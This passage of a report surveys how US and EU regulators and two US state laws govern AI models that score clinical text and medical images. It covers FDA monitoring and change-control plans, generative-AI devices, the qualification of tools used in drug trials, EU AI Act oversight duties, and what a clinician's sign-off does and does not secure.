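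A model that passes these tests can still get worse when patients, interview methods or clinicians' habits change. The draft recommends a plan for monitoring the device after it goes on sale. The FDA generally wouldn't require the plan in a 510(k) application, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency could make monitoring a condition of approval for higher-risk devices.

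Companies should also tell the FDA how the version they sell differs from the version they tested. This could be difficult for a company that rents its model from a provider. When the provider retires a version, the replacement may rate more harshly or leniently, as Sunkavalli found with essays.

Separate guidance lets a company agree some changes with the FDA in advance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a predetermined change control plan describes which modifications the company will make and how it will assess them. The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and issued the current final version in August 2025. A plan might require a new model's scores on a fixed set of transcripts to fall within a set distance of the old model's, but it couldn't easily cover a replacement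 whose behaviour nobody has seen.

#### Generative AI

The FDA has no specific guidance yet for devices that use generative AI, which includes large language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on these devices (FDA, 2026), which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper's 26 questions cover risk, testing before sale, monitoring and the general-purpose models on which devices depend.

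The FDA proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. Software that scores depression for a clinician to review would rank low on independence, but an error could still be serious if it hid a risk of suicide.

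RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper, and the FDA plans to draft guidance over the coming year. MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### Measuring tools for drug trials

Regulators have a separate process, called qualification, for rating tools used in drug trials, where ratings are used to judge a treatment rather than to decide one patient's care. A regulator accepts a tool for a stated use in drug development, and different companies can then rely on it for that use without having to justify it again each time.

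The leading AI precedent is PathAI's AIM-NASH, which grades digital images of liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. Researchers use these grades to decide who can enter a trial and whether the drug works, but pathologists often disagree about them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified the tool in March 2025, after finding that its readings varied less than those from the usual consensus of three pathologists. The FDA qualified it in December 2025.

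A pathologist still has to examine the image and accept or reject the tool's grades. This resembles a clinician editing a model's score, so the final grade isn't independent of the software.

AIM-NASH is only a partial precedent for rating clinical text, because it rates images. A pathologist can check the same tissue for scarring, whereas a transcript may not contain the evidence needed for a score.

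In January 2024, the FDA admitted an AI measure of depression and anxiety from the company Deliberate AI to ISTAND, a programme for new kinds of drug development tools that don't fit the older qualification routes. The measure uses patients' behaviour to estimate how severe their symptoms are, and is intended as an outcome measure in trials.

Admission to the FDA's review is the first of three stages. The developer must then agree on a plan with the FDA and submit the full evidence, so admission doesn't mean that the FDA has found the scores valid. The developer also has to define exactly how trials would use the tool. Software that replaces a trained rater needs stronger evidence than software that flags ratings for a second look.

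### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law usually requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

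These duties require more than a signature, since clinicians can't oversee the scoring if they have no time to read the transcript or no authority to change the score. But the Act doesn't require clinicians to record their own scores before seeing the software's, and the trial in Pakistan of doctors trained to use AI suggests that awareness of automation bias may not prevent it.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028. Hospitals and companies should check the amended text before planning around either date.

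### Two state laws

Illinois restricts AI in therapy through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to prepare records and therapy notes, analyse anonymised data for trends, and find outside resources for clients. The therapist remains responsible for everything the AI produces. The client must consent in writing if the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session.

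The law bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The law also bars therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states, and makes no exception for output the therapist has reviewed. Using a model to score a client's loss of interest could fall under that ban even if the therapist signs off on every score, although the wording is open to interpretation.

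California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health plans to use AI to help review whether care is medically necessary, but the tool may not itself deny, delay or change care on those grounds. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make that decision. The tool must also base its output on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not solely on data about a group. An insurer could therefore use a model to find evidence of depression in a patient's notes, but couldn't refuse the patient therapy because of a low score alone.

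### What a signature secures

These rules let a person reject a model's output, and some make that person responsible for the result. Patients then have someone to question, and a clinician responsible for a score has a reason to read the transcript. A rule that names a decision-maker also stops a company from attributing a denial to the software alone.

A clinician's sign-off assigns responsibility for a model's score, but it doesn't show what score the clinician would have given alone. It can also put the blame for a model's recurring error on someone who sees too few of the affected patients to detect the pattern.

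A clinic can measure how well its clinicians catch wrong scores before signing by planting errors in practice cases. If clinicians correct 30 of 50 planted errors and sign off on the other 20, their review catches about 60% of errors like those.
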